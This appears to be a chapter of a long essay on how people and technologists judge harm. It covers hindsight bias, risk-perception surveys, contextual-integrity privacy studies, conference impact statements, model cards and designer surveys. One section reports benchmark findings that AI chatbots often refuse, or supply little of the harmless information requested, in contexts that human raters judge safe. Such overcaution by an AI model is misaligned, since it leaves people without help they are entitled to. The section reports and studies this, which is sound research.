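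When a harm occurs, it gives some evidence about how likely it was. Suppose a reviewer thinks the chance of a serious case of stalking through a new feature in its first year is either 1% or 10%, and considers the two equally likely. Her overall estimate is 5.5%. If a case occurs, she should be about 91% sure that the higher figure is right, because a case is ten times as likely under it, and her estimate should rise to about 9.2%. She would be right to take the feature's risk more seriously, but wrong to say that she had thought it was that high all along or that the team should have known the figure was 9.2%, because the best estimate from the evidence available before the case was 5.5%.

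Hindsight also makes it easy to see which fact mattered. An investigator who knows that a man found his wife through a shared family account will start from that account and notice a warning about it in an old email. The people who received that email may have had three hundred others that week, warning of things that never happened. Because the fact the team left out now looks obvious, the investigator may conclude that the team was unusually careless, and so see little need to change how the next team works.

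Hindsight bias doesn't excuse every team that failed to foresee a harm. If women's shelters had already reported the same misuse of similar products, the team could have found out by asking, and blaming it for not asking doesn't depend on hindsight. It makes sense to judge a team by whether it asked who could see the map and what those people might do with it. By that standard, a team that never asked was careless even if nobody misused its product, though outcome bias makes it look as though it did nothing wrong.

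## Surveys that measure how much each circumstance counts

Most of the experiments described so far changed one thing at a time, such as whether a teacher had given permission or which case the participant read first. They can show that a circumstance matters, but not how much compared with others. A survey can measure this by asking people to rate many cases that differ in several ways at once. Researchers can then calculate how much the ratings change with each difference. The oldest surveys of this kind are about dangerous technologies. Later ones cover uses of personal information and requests to AI systems.

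### Deaths and everything else

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from Americans' behaviour how much risk they would accept. For activities such as hunting, skiing and using electricity, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit, estimated from what people spent on the activity or earned from it. He concluded that, for about the same benefit, people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from ones imposed on them.

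Starr inferred which risks people accept from the risks they had tolerated. But a man who drives an unsafe car may not know it is unsafe, or may not be able to afford a better one. Imposed risks also tend to differ from chosen ones in other ways. A burst dam, for example, kills many people at once and gives them little chance to save themselves. Choice alone may therefore not explain the factor of 1,000.

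Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, surgery and nuclear power. They also judged how much risk would be acceptable for each, and rated each risk on nine characteristics, such as whether people take it voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is and how much they dread it.

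The members thought most of the current risks were too high. The risks they perceived had little to do with the benefits, but they called higher levels of risk acceptable when the benefits were greater. Whether a risk was voluntary mattered, as Starr had said, but so did control and familiarity, and many of the characteristics were correlated. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes two underlying dimensions that also appeared in a larger set of 81 hazards. One is dread, which combines lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The other is how new, invisible and poorly understood a danger is. The public's ratings of risk rose mainly with dread.

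The same article compares the public's rankings of the 30 items with those of 15 professional risk assessors. In this selection, 1 is the riskiest:

| | League members | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths per year, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. The public's correlations were between about 0.5 and 0.6. Not knowing the death figures can't fully explain this gap, because League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year and still ranked it first for risk. They were worried about a disastrous year, in which many of them thought more than 10,000 people would die.

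Experts who think in annual deaths multiply the number of deaths by their probability. By this measure, a power station that kills one worker every year and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people both have an expected toll of one death a year. Someone can accept this arithmetic and still fear the second station more, because an accident of that size would also destroy a town, and the people living nearby never agreed to the danger.

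### Is the public mistaken?

Cass Sunstein thinks that much of the gap between how experts and the public judge risk comes from public error. In *The Laws of Fear* (2002), a review of Slovic's research, he argues that people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and that strong feelings make them neglect how unlikely it is. He doubts that a high dread rating proves that people have a considered view about which deaths are worse, since they may report dread simply because they are frightened.

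Sunstein also thinks that whether a risk is "voluntary" often depends on how difficult or expensive it is to avoid. A commuter could stop driving and a city resident could move away from the smog, but either change would be a burden, so neither risk is entirely chosen or entirely imposed. He accepts that some circumstances deserve weight, such as unusual suffering before death or a burden that falls mainly on the poor. He wants governments to estimate the deaths and costs first, and then allow for these circumstances openly.

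Slovic grants that the public makes factual mistakes, but thinks that its idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that experts' calculations leave out. Dan Kahan, Slovic and colleagues go further in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), arguing that people's values shape which dangers they believe in. Americans who favour equality, for example, tend to worry about guns causing deaths, while those who favour individual self-reliance tend to worry about honest people being unable to defend themselves. On this view, officials who treat such fears as errors to correct take a political question away from the public.

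In *Misfearing*, his reply of the same year, Sunstein says that a democracy should respond to people's values, but not to their factual mistakes. Someone whose politics lead him to overestimate the deaths from pesticides is still wrong about the number. Sunstein's view seems right for any belief that could fail the forecast test. But more knowledge doesn't always lead people to agree. In a 2012 study of 1,540 American adults, Kahan and colleagues found that people who understood science and numbers best were the most divided over the dangers of climate change.

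The two sides are partly arguing about different judgements. How many people a reactor accident would kill is a forecast, and participants who expected 100,000 deaths may have been badly wrong. Whether dying from a risk someone chose is as bad as dying from one a company imposed is a moral question. The two people may have lost equally good lives, so on the standard account they were harmed equally, but the company may also have wronged the second. A rating of "risk" mixes the two judgements. Dread is harder to classify because fear can itself be a harm. A family that sleeps badly for years beside a chemical plant is harmed even if the plant never leaks.

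There is also clear evidence that people misjudge risk. In an experiment that Slovic himself helped run in 2000, people who read that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits judged its risks to be lower, though they had learned nothing about its risks. A preregistered replication by Emir Efendić and colleagues (2022) again found that information about either risks or benefits affected judgements of the other. People seem to judge both by whether they like the technology, which supports Sunstein's view.

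The evidence about experts is weaker than it looks in the table. The comparison included only 15 experts, too few to represent a profession. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies in 2001 and found little good evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately. Many of the studies didn't account for differences in age, sex and education between the two groups.

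The findings about the public have held up better. Ariel Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber repeated the 1978 survey online with American participants and reported in 2016 that the two dimensions, and their usefulness for predicting which risks people accept, had hardly changed. But the close fit comes from averaging many people's ratings. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, found that the same characteristics explain only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation between individual ratings. So the public dreads nuclear power on average, but that is a poor guide to what one person living near a reactor thinks.

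### Who receives the information, and on what terms

Contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, can make a list of circumstances more systematic. According to Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, the theory describes a flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the subject (the person the information is about), the recipient, the type of information, and the terms of the transfer. For example, a patient gives a doctor medical data about herself for a check-up. A flow respects privacy if it fits the norms of its setting. An analysis that omits any of the five parameters is inconclusive.

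In the location-sharing example, a woman's phone (sender) tells her partner (recipient) where she is (type of information) because they live together and both agreed to it (terms). She is also the subject. After she leaves him, the phone still sends him her location, but his role has changed to former partner and the terms no longer hold. The app records neither change. A product description such as "shares your location with contacts you choose" also leaves out the recipient's role and the terms, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether a given flow is proper.

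Breaking a norm is not automatically bad under the theory. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu explain that a new flow should be compared with the old one in three steps. The first is to ask who gains, who loses and what harm the flow may do, the second is to consider its effect on values such as fairness, and the third is to ask whether it serves the purposes of the setting. A flow that fits a norm may also deserve this scrutiny, because norms can result from some people's interests winning out over others'. In a community where everyone expects a husband to know his wife's whereabouts, tracking her fits the norm, but it would still be worth asking who gains and who loses.

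In *Measuring Privacy* (2016), Kirsten Martin and Helen Nissenbaum turned the theory into a survey to retest two standard measures of public opinion. One asked how "sensitive" people find various kinds of information. The other, by Alan Westin, sorted people into privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned".

They repeated the main parts of both with 569 people, who also rated a series of vignettes by how well each met their expectations of privacy. Each vignette followed roughly the same sentence: information about a certain topic is collected by a certain party for a certain purpose. The researchers varied the party and the purpose systematically. With this design, called a *factorial vignette survey*, they could estimate a separate effect for each part of the sentence. In its simplest form:

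rating = average + effect of the type of information + effect of the recipient + effect of the use

Whether the use of sensitive information met people's expectations depended heavily on who received the information and what they did with it. Westin's categories mattered little by comparison. Even the "unconcerned" thought the vignettes, on average, didn't meet their expectations, and people in all the categories broadly agreed about what violates privacy.

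Leaving the recipient out of a survey question can make the results misleading. Suppose everyone rates a doctor's use of their health information at +60, on a scale from −100 to +100, and an advertiser's use at −80. If a survey asks only about "health information", people have to imagine the recipient. If 70% imagine an advertiser and 30% a doctor, the average is 0.7 × (−80) + 0.3 × 60 = −38. If hospitals are in the news more the next year and only half imagine an advertiser, the average rises to −10. A newspaper could then report that the public has become more relaxed about medical privacy, even though everyone would still rate each use the same.

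People often argue that the public doesn't really care about privacy, since people object to tracking in surveys but sign up for loyalty cards and apps anyway. Martin and Nissenbaum use their results to reply that behaviour responds to details that the survey questions omit. That explains part of the gap between what people say and what they do, but rating a vignette is different from refusing a discount. FeldmanHall's volunteers also expected to behave better than people did when real money was at stake. Martin and Nissenbaum surveyed only 569 people, and the survey's sentence had three blanks, while the theory has five parameters. According to Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, Martin and Nissenbaum deliberately simplified the sentence to make it easier to read.

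Larger surveys have used the same method. In one about mobile apps, which Martin worked on, 1,915 people rated about 40 vignettes each, 77,480 in all. For *What Is It About Location?* (2020), Martin and Nissenbaum asked a nationally representative sample of 1,500 Americans to judge how appropriate various kinds of location tracking were. The scenarios varied in who collected the data, for how long, from what source, and what the collector inferred from it. People were consistently most hostile to data brokers, companies that gather and sell personal information. The length of the tracking mattered only when the scenario didn't mention inferences. Martin and Nissenbaum suggest that people worry about a month of tracking because of what somebody could learn from it.

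People also reacted much more strongly to tracking that revealed a place, such as home, work or a shop, than to tracking by GPS coordinates. Anyone can turn coordinates into an address with a map, so the two descriptions may describe nearly the same practice. A person who knows this and still rates tracking by coordinates as much milder has probably failed the contradiction test, unless she thinks a company that stores only numbers is less likely to look them up. Many respondents may not have thought of using a map, which would be context neglect. Either way, a company that writes "latitude and longitude" in its privacy notice will probably alarm fewer people than one that writes "your home".

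### The same request in two settings

Developers of AI chatbots need to decide which requests their systems should refuse, and they usually test the systems on lists of dangerous-looking requests with no information about who is asking. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) added that information. It took 450 requests in 45 categories from an existing test and paired each with two contexts, one meant to make answering safe and the other unsafe. The contexts follow the parameters of contextual integrity. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations as safe or unsafe.

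*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) reuses these requests and gives an example of how a user's reason can change the way one of them looks. Someone asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, which looks like preparation for fraud. The user then explains that he is taking a marketing course and studying how influencers present themselves.

Context significantly changed people's judgements (p < 0.0001), and Sun and colleagues say that people judge the same answer very differently depending on the situation. The p-value shows only that the difference is very unlikely to be chance, not that it is large. With 9,450 judgements in each kind of context, a gap of about three percentage points would be enough to produce that p-value if the judgements were independent. The results for separate categories are better evidence of a broad effect. Zheng and colleagues dropped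 the categories in which context made no real difference to the labels, which were only four of the 45.

People's judgements did not shift significantly between the safe and unsafe contexts in three of those four: evading the police, explicit content that isn't sexual, and promoting social stereotypes. Perhaps people think a stereotype does the same damage whoever asks for it, or perhaps the contexts left out the facts that would have mattered. The effect may also have been too small to detect, since a shift of nine percentage points could easily be missed if each category has ten requests.

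In the fourth category, crimes involving children, every request is labelled "unsafe" in both contexts. According to the notes that BriansIDP posted with the *CASE-Bench* data, these labels follow the rule of the earlier test that supplied the requests. Many people probably do think no circumstance could excuse such a request, but because the researchers decided these labels, they can't be used to measure how much context matters to the raters.

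Sun and colleagues wrote each pair of contexts to push judgements in opposite directions, so their results are closer to the largest effect context can have than to its usual effect. The raters also knew the context for certain, whereas a chatbot has only the user's word for it, and a fraudster can claim to be taking a marketing course. People who rate an answer as safe for a genuine student may still reasonably want the chatbot to be careful about giving it.

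The models that Sun and colleagues tested often disagreed with people, especially commercial models in safe contexts. AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench*, a Stanford summary of the results, lists seven models from 2023 and 2024 that matched the majority of raters on 78% to 89% of the combinations. Models do make some use of context. Zheng and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them newer than those seven, against a checklist of the harmless information that each user needed. The models supplied 10.5% to 37.6% of that information when given only the request, and 25.1% to 72.1% when also told its harmless purpose.

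Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* that the harm from personal advice about money and health depends on who receives it. A strict diet plan may help one well-meaning user and endanger another who is recovering from an eating disorder, so a "safe" label based only on the user's intentions would miss the danger to the second user.

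### What the request contains and who is rating it

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of people's disagreement about how harmful requests are comes from the requests and how much from the raters. The researchers had a language model write milder and more dangerous versions of thousands of requests, then chose 150, mostly borderline ones. A hundred Americans each rated all 150 from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and one about trafficking children as an example of 100.

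Other models labelled each request with the kinds of harmful act involved, the possible effects, and the human values at stake. These features explained about 27% of the variation in the ratings. Requests connected with harm to children, self-harm or crime got higher ratings. With the other features held constant, features such as psychological harm, social harm and cultural diversity tended to go with lower ratings, though this doesn't mean that people think psychological harm makes a request safer. Li and colleagues conclude that people give more weight to immediate, physical dangers than to abstract or institutional ones.

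The raters' own characteristics explained much less, about 2% of the variation, or 7% when combinations of characteristics were included. People who had experienced more abuse online, or used social media more, gave higher ratings. Men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion had no clear effect by themselves, although race and sexual orientation slightly changed how much weight people gave to harm to children.

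The findings about raters need more caution than those about requests. The 15,000 ratings came from only 100 raters, and the statistical model for the raters' characteristics didn't allow for some people being stricter than others. It therefore gave one strict person's 150 ratings too much weight as evidence about everyone of the same sex or education. A few unusually strict people could account for some of the differences between groups. A study would need many more male raters to show that men judge harm more leniently.

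People disagreed most about requests of medium to high danger, such as a question about what academic papers on self-harm report. Li and colleagues treat this disagreement as a sign of different values. But the raters saw only the request, not who was asking or why. One may have pictured a nurse and another a desperate teenager. Earlier experiments found that people differ in whom they assume to be vulnerable, so some of the disagreement may be about facts the survey left out. Giving the same raters a context for each request, as Sun and colleagues did, could show how much disagreement remains.

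Individual raters were fairly consistent, whatever the source of their differences. Li and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 guess 50 of one person's ratings. Its guesses were off by about 20 points out of 100 when it had seen that person's ratings of 100 other requests, and by about 25 points when it had seen the group's average ratings instead. Average ratings therefore leave out a good deal of what each person thinks.

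### What people weigh and what they ought to weigh

All these surveys measure how much a circumstance matters to people within the range of cases they saw. The recipient of health information will seem to matter far more if the possible recipients range from a doctor to a data broker than if they range from a doctor to a nurse at the same clinic. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline requests, so differences between requests probably explained less of the variation than they would have in a list that ran evenly from requests about the weather to requests about trafficking. A statement such as "control matters twice as much as the number of deaths" is therefore incomplete without the range of cases it is based on.

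A large weight also does not show that people are right to give it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticise researchers who treat average preferences as norms. In the United States, doctors must report certain diseases to the authorities. Many patients would rate that as a breach of confidence, but it protects other people from infection, so a survey of patients alone would give the wrong impression of whether the rule is good. Even if League members had rated nuclear power 100 times as dangerous as driving, that would not settle whether dread should have so much influence on which power stations a country builds.

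A survey could get closer to finding errors by asking people afterwards whether a circumstance should have counted. When researchers did this with judgements of doctors, many participants said that the outcome shouldn't matter, even though it had affected their own judgements. The same question might show that some people who accept tracking by GPS coordinates have no reason for preferring it to tracking by address. Like the missing-fact test, though, this method relies on people's own standards, so it wouldn't detect the error of a man who sincerely believes that a husband is entitled to know where his wife is.

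## What technologists write and say when asked about harm

Unlike the people who took those surveys, technologists have to think of the relevant circumstances themselves, usually before anyone has used what they are building. Thousands of them have written about possible harms in research papers and notes that accompany software. Smaller numbers have told interviewers and survey researchers how they deal with harm at work.

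### Impact statements at a machine-learning conference

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, began requiring every paper to include a "broader impact" statement discussing the ethics of the work and its possible effects on society, good and bad. The rule closely followed a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and other computer scientists, who had called for peer reviewers to consider such effects.

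The organisers gave little guidance. Statements could be any length, because they didn't count towards the page limit, and researchers doing very theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, point out that it was also unclear how a bad statement would affect a paper's chances of acceptance. The organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but said they might reject papers on ethical grounds.

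Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words. The shortest statement was "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT. In about 10% of papers the authors declined to discuss impacts. The figure was 25% for theory papers and 2% for application papers. The organisers had told theorists they didn't have to discuss impacts, but three quarters of theory papers included some discussion anyway.

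The same team found that statements used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. They call this a crude measure, because someone who writes that a method could help hospitals describes a benefit without using any of the counted words. A survey of 50 researchers by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault suggests one reason many statements were thin. Most of the authors they surveyed had spent less than two hours on their statement, and nearly half had spent less than one.

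Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 randomly chosen statements and found that efficiency came up most often (30%), followed by bias and fairness (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 6% mentioned effects on jobs, and 6% mentioned misinformation or other effects on the media. Many authors treated efficiency as good in itself, without explaining who would gain from it.

About 64% of the statements mentioned somebody or something the work might affect, but often this was only a field such as healthcare. A reader can't tell from "healthcare" who will use a tool, on which patients, or what happens if it fails. A few authors were much more specific. One team wrote that its planning algorithm might encourage health services to use automated calls and texts, and that community health workers could lose their jobs as a result. Another team, by contrast, declared that its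 research would put nobody at a disadvantage.

Some authors wrote that the consequences of their work were difficult to discuss because they depended on how people applied it. These authors had noticed that harm depends on context, but treated this as a reason to say no more. They could instead have described two or three likely uses and said who might be hurt in each.

### Failures of imagination

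Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, offered an explanation for such gaps before the conference had published its papers. They suggest that researchers often miss harms because they picture too few people, uses and settings. They call this a "failure of imagination", a phrase borrowed from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for forecasts too simple to capture what the future will be like.

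They read 35 of the accepted papers that were already online. Some authors took "harm" to mean only war, a mass disaster or an obstacle to selling the technology. Others attributed bad intentions to users but not to developers. Several presented technical improvements as automatically good for society. One team wrote that if its method failed, it would confuse researchers or engineers but have no negative effects on society.

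Boyarskaya and colleagues argue that designers would think about harm better if they started from the people affected, including those who never use the system. A site that lets students rate their teachers, for example, can harm a teacher who has never opened it. They say designers should ask how easily each group can be hurt, how much control it has over what the system does, how people interact with the system, and when and how a harm might happen. A general checklist may not prompt these questions about circumstances, because it often ignores the differences between technologies.

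The team calls its explanation a conjecture, and 35 papers can't confirm it. The team illustrates its list of worrying patterns with quotations but gives no counts. Authors who leave a harm out of a statement may also have thought of it and chosen not to mention it. None of these three analyses shows that an author made a mistake. The forecast test would require following the papers to see what came of them, and the missing-fact test would require showing the authors what they had left out and asking whether it mattered.

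### From statements to a checklist

The requirement lasted one year. In 2021 a new group of organisers said that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility, and replaced the separate statement with a checklist. NeurIPS (2026) still uses one. Authors don't need a section on broader impacts, but they have to complete the checklist, where they say whether the paper discusses positive and negative effects on society. They can put that discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now has to fit within the page limit, which leaves less space for technical content.

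The conference also publishes a code of ethics that lists harms such as injury, discrimination, surveillance, harassment and damage to the environment. In it, the conference asks authors to consider foreseeable situations in which using the technology could hurt others, whether directly, through side effects or through misuse. This comes closer to asking about context than the 2020 instructions did.

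Other conferences have adopted similar rules. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main conferences on language processing, bases its checklist largely on the one NeurIPS introduced in 2021. One of those conferences, EMNLP, now publishes the completed checklists of accepted papers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

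An author can answer "No" to the question about society and give a reason. *ModHiFi* (2025) answers "No" on the grounds that its work is foundational and not tied to any application. *Queries Knew More Than We Thought* (2026), which is about software that divides a picture into its parts, answers "No" because it says any impacts would be indirect and depend on how others used the software. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) answers "Yes". It describes its own effects as negligible but discusses the dangers of its field in an appendix. *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (2026), a paper on designing chips, answers "No" but then names two harms that a discussion could have covered. One is that more people might run AI systems that need a lot of computing power.

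Four examples can't show how common each answer is. Counting the answers properly would be harder than it was in 2020, when the old rule produced many poor statements but everybody knew where to find them. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers*, a bachelor's thesis (Wielinga, 2026), reports that five people filled in the checklist for about 80 NeurIPS papers from 2024 and agreed less often about broader impacts than about more objective items. A language model given the same task often answered "no" because it found no section with that heading, while the human readers had found the discussion spread through the paper.

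### What developers warn users about

People who publish AI models often describe them in a *model card*, a short document about what the model does and how it may fail. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected every card that was on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in July 2024. They wanted to compare what developers warn about with what researchers worry about and with the harms that reach the news.

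The team searched 461,181 cards for sections on risks, limitations, misuse and similar topics. They found such sections in 64,116 cards, but in about 85% of these the section had no real content, usually because the developer had left in the template's placeholder text. The other 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of a risk, many copied from one card to another. The team used the language model GPT-4o to extract the risks and sort them into seven categories, and checked samples by hand. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 84% of a sample of 50 risks. After removing duplicates, the team had 2,863 distinct risks.

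The data on researchers' views came from the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The data on actual harms came from the AI Incident Database, in which volunteer editors had recorded 869 incidents from news reports by January 2025. The table shows how the entries in each source divide among the categories.

| Kind of risk or harm | Developers' warnings | Researchers' lists | Incidents in the news |
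|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and system failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The top row combines bias and toxic content, which made up over 44% of developers' warnings and 27% of incidents, with system failures, which made up 37% of warnings and 24% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers' concerns are valid, since these two categories account for about half of all recorded harms. But they also conclude that developers and researchers tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation.

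The comparison is hard to interpret, partly because the figures are shares that add up to 100%. If developers wrote twice as many warnings about fraud and the same number about bias as before, the share for bias would fall, although they would be no less concerned about it. So the table shows only that bias takes up more of developers' warnings than of the news, not that they worry too much about it.

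News reports are also a poor measure of some harms. A journalist can write about a robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured warehouse workers, because it happened on one day in one place. It is much harder to report that thousands of people's jobs have become slightly worse over ten years, or to show that AI was the cause. Rao and colleagues accept this, and regard the researchers' 18% for social, economic and environmental harm as forward-looking. The 4% in the news is therefore weak evidence of whether the researchers are exaggerating. The database also counts a scam that costs families their savings and an embarrassing set of search results as one incident each.

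This comparison would also make a warning that prevented harm look like a false alarm. If a developer warns that a model handles a certain dialect badly, and users then avoid using the model for that dialect, no incident occurs.

Finally, the news reported harms that some of the developers had no reason to forecast. A model card describes one model, and 62% of the models on Hugging Face handle language. Somebody who publishes a program for sorting customer reviews hasn't made a mistake by leaving out fake videos. A fairer test would compare each model's card with the harm that people later did with that model.

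Malicious use accounted for 22% of incidents but only 4% of developers' warnings, and errors by GPT-4o are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The share of researchers' warnings was much closer, at 17%, so the claim that they overlook misuse is weaker. One entry in the catalogue shows how a true warning can be of little use. The card for a text-to-video model lists the risk "outputs realistic faces", but not who might want such faces or what they might do with them. In one incident in the database, swindlers used fake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. Rao and colleagues recommend that every description of a risk should at least state the situation in which the harm might occur.

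How much developers wrote may be more revealing than the categories. Only about 2% of cards contained any real information about risk. The share of cards with a risk section, even an empty one, fell from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024. Many of these models are slight variations on somebody else's, and their developers may have assumed that the original card was enough. That would be reasonable if the users and purpose stayed the same, but people often adapt a model to use it for something else.

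### What technologists say about their own work

Written warnings can't show what their writers thought of but left out, so some researchers have asked technologists directly. For *"That's important, but..."* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers from several branches of computer science. The interviewees generally thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their work but rarely did so, mainly because they had no established procedure for it and because academic life rewards fast progress and publications.

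*What 96 Designers Taught Us About Harm* reports similar answers from industry. In May and June 2023 the researchers surveyed 96 designers in the United States who had at least three years' experience and worked on digital products for the public. Thirty-nine felt very or extremely confident that they could identify harm their work might cause, and 20 felt unconfident. But 45 said it was only slightly easy, or not at all easy, for designers to consider harm. Fifty said their teams discussed ethics and harm occasionally or never, and four said their teams did so every day.

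The designers who felt extremely confident tended to be the least experienced. The paper suggests that they may have overestimated their ability, as beginners sometimes do. But nobody tested how well the designers could identify harm, so the survey can't show whose confidence was justified. One designer reported understanding the general kinds of harm but not the particular ways harm might arise in their own industry.

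The survey also separated harms that can occur together in a particular context. Designers had to choose the type of harm that mattered most in their work, and the form listed stalking under physical harm and surveillance under privacy harm. Someone designing location sharing would have had to pick one, although a man who watches his former partner on a map may be doing both. Privacy got the most votes, 35, but five participants pointed out that the types overlap.

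Another question is whom technologists picture as users. In *Innovating like an optimist, preparing like a pessimist*, a talk about consequences that technologists fail to anticipate, Fiesler quotes a 2022 paper that she wrote with Shamika Klassen. The paper is about teaching ethics to computing students through speculation in the style of *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong. A speaker in the quoted passage says that people rely on their own experience unless someone prompts them very carefully, and that nearly all of them chose "a middle-class white person" when they had to invent a user.

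This resembles the false consensus effect, but it is one person's impression, and there may be another explanation. Students who aren't white or middle-class may also have invented such a user, because films and advertisements had taught them to think of that person as normal. Either way, a student who invents a user with nothing to fear is unlikely to ask what happens if the user's partner is violent.

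### Intuitions and transplanted tools

Umbrello (2018), in *The moral psychology of value sensitive design*, argues that technologists miss harms because of how people in general make moral judgements. In *value sensitive design*, designers try to work out early how a technology will affect what people care about, including people who will never use it. Umbrello thinks the judgements this method depends on come mostly from moral intuition, and that intuition is open to bias, especially when a technology is new or controversial. He relies on Haidt's view that people judge first and look for reasons afterwards.

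He also cites the philosopher Klein, who argues that our moral intuitions developed for dealing with other people and work badly when a long and complicated chain of causes separates a technology from its effects. Klein suggests imagining the technology as a person. If a man stood outside a woman's house and phoned her ex-husband whenever she left, any designer would be alarmed. A dot moving on a map gives the ex-husband the same information but looks harmless.

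The argument is plausible but theoretical, and it includes no data about designers. Haidt's account is also disputed, as participants' doubts about the story of Julie and Mark showed. Bias can make people exaggerate harm as well as miss it. Umbrello's main example is drugs and devices that improve mental abilities, and the studies he cites suggest that biases tend to make people too negative about them. By that reasoning, intuition may lead designers to worry too much about strange inventions and too little about an ordinary menu setting.

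Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues describe errors that have more to do with how computer scientists work. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), they name five "traps" for people who try to build fair software:

- They study the software but not the people around it, for example by testing a score that predicts reoffending without asking what judges do with it.
- They carry a tool into a setting it wasn't built for.
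- They treat an idea such as fairness as if a formula could capture all of it.
- They overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it.
- They assume that the best solution must involve technology.

The *portability trap*, Selbst and colleagues' term for carrying a tool into a new setting, matters most for context neglect because computer scientists learn to value code that works anywhere. Boyarskaya and colleagues give the example of programs that detect positive or negative feeling in text. Developers made them for product reviews, and others later used them to predict whether somebody might be suicidal. Misreading a sarcastic kettle review does very little harm, but the same mistake by the same code could be fatal when the writer is suicidal.

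Sometimes users take a tool into a new setting. Zoom built its video calls mainly for companies with their own technical staff, but in 2020 schools and families began to rely on them. When strangers broke into calls to abuse participants, Zoom's chief executive said of the risks and misuse that "we never thought about that", a remark that Fiesler quotes in her talk. A couple's separation is enough to put location sharing in a setting that nobody designed it for.

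The traps are categories for mistakes that Selbst and colleagues had noticed. They don't show how often each mistake happens or why people make it. A developer may bring a tool built for shops into a hospital because she hasn't thought about how the two differ, or because her manager has already sold it to the hospital.

### Bias or incentives?

That second explanation leads to a serious objection to every account that blames bias or a lack of imagination. Technologists may overlook harms mainly because their employers don't reward them for finding any. The Computing Community Consortium's *Addressing Harms* (2024), a statement by a group of computing researchers, argues that many harms are "willfully unforeseen". Companies reward employees for writing code that brings immediate local benefit, and universities promote people for publications and grants, so people in either place gain little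 by describing what could go wrong.

The designers' answers support this view. Asked what stopped them from considering harm, 65 of the 96 chose conflicting goals or priorities, 61 a lack of time or resources, 57 a lack of knowledge or training, 52 resistance from stakeholders such as managers and clients, and 42 the culture of their company or team. In their own words, 23 described a conflict with profit or other business interests. One designer said that whenever they noticed something, they had to choose between letting it go and facing personal consequences for speaking up. That designer didn't lack imagination, and neither did the chip researchers, who thought of two harms while explaining why their paper didn't discuss any.

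But people can't reliably report their own oversights, because a designer who remembers a deadline that stopped her from raising one problem may never have noticed others. The survey's list of barriers didn't include "I didn't think of it", which is less comfortable to say than "I had no time". The survey also recruited volunteers through design newsletters and online groups, and people who already care about harm may have been more willing to answer. They would also be more likely to notice problems and feel frustrated that nobody listens.

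The NeurIPS rule is a rough test of whether technologists can think of harms when asked. An earlier study by Abeba Birhane and colleagues had found that influential machine learning papers hardly ever discussed harms to society. Once the conference required a statement, about 80% contained at least one word for something negative. So most authors could think of something, and their earlier silence was probably due more to custom and incentives than to inability. However, many named harms their field was already discussing, such as bias and threats to privacy.

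Model cards show the same pattern. Developers often admit that their models are biased, but they warn much less often that swindlers might misuse them. Incentives alone don't explain this well, because the warning is hardly more embarrassing than the admission. A better explanation is that researchers have published standard tests for bias, so developers know what to look for and what to write. Developers can't learn how a swindler in another country chooses his victims by running tests on their own computers.

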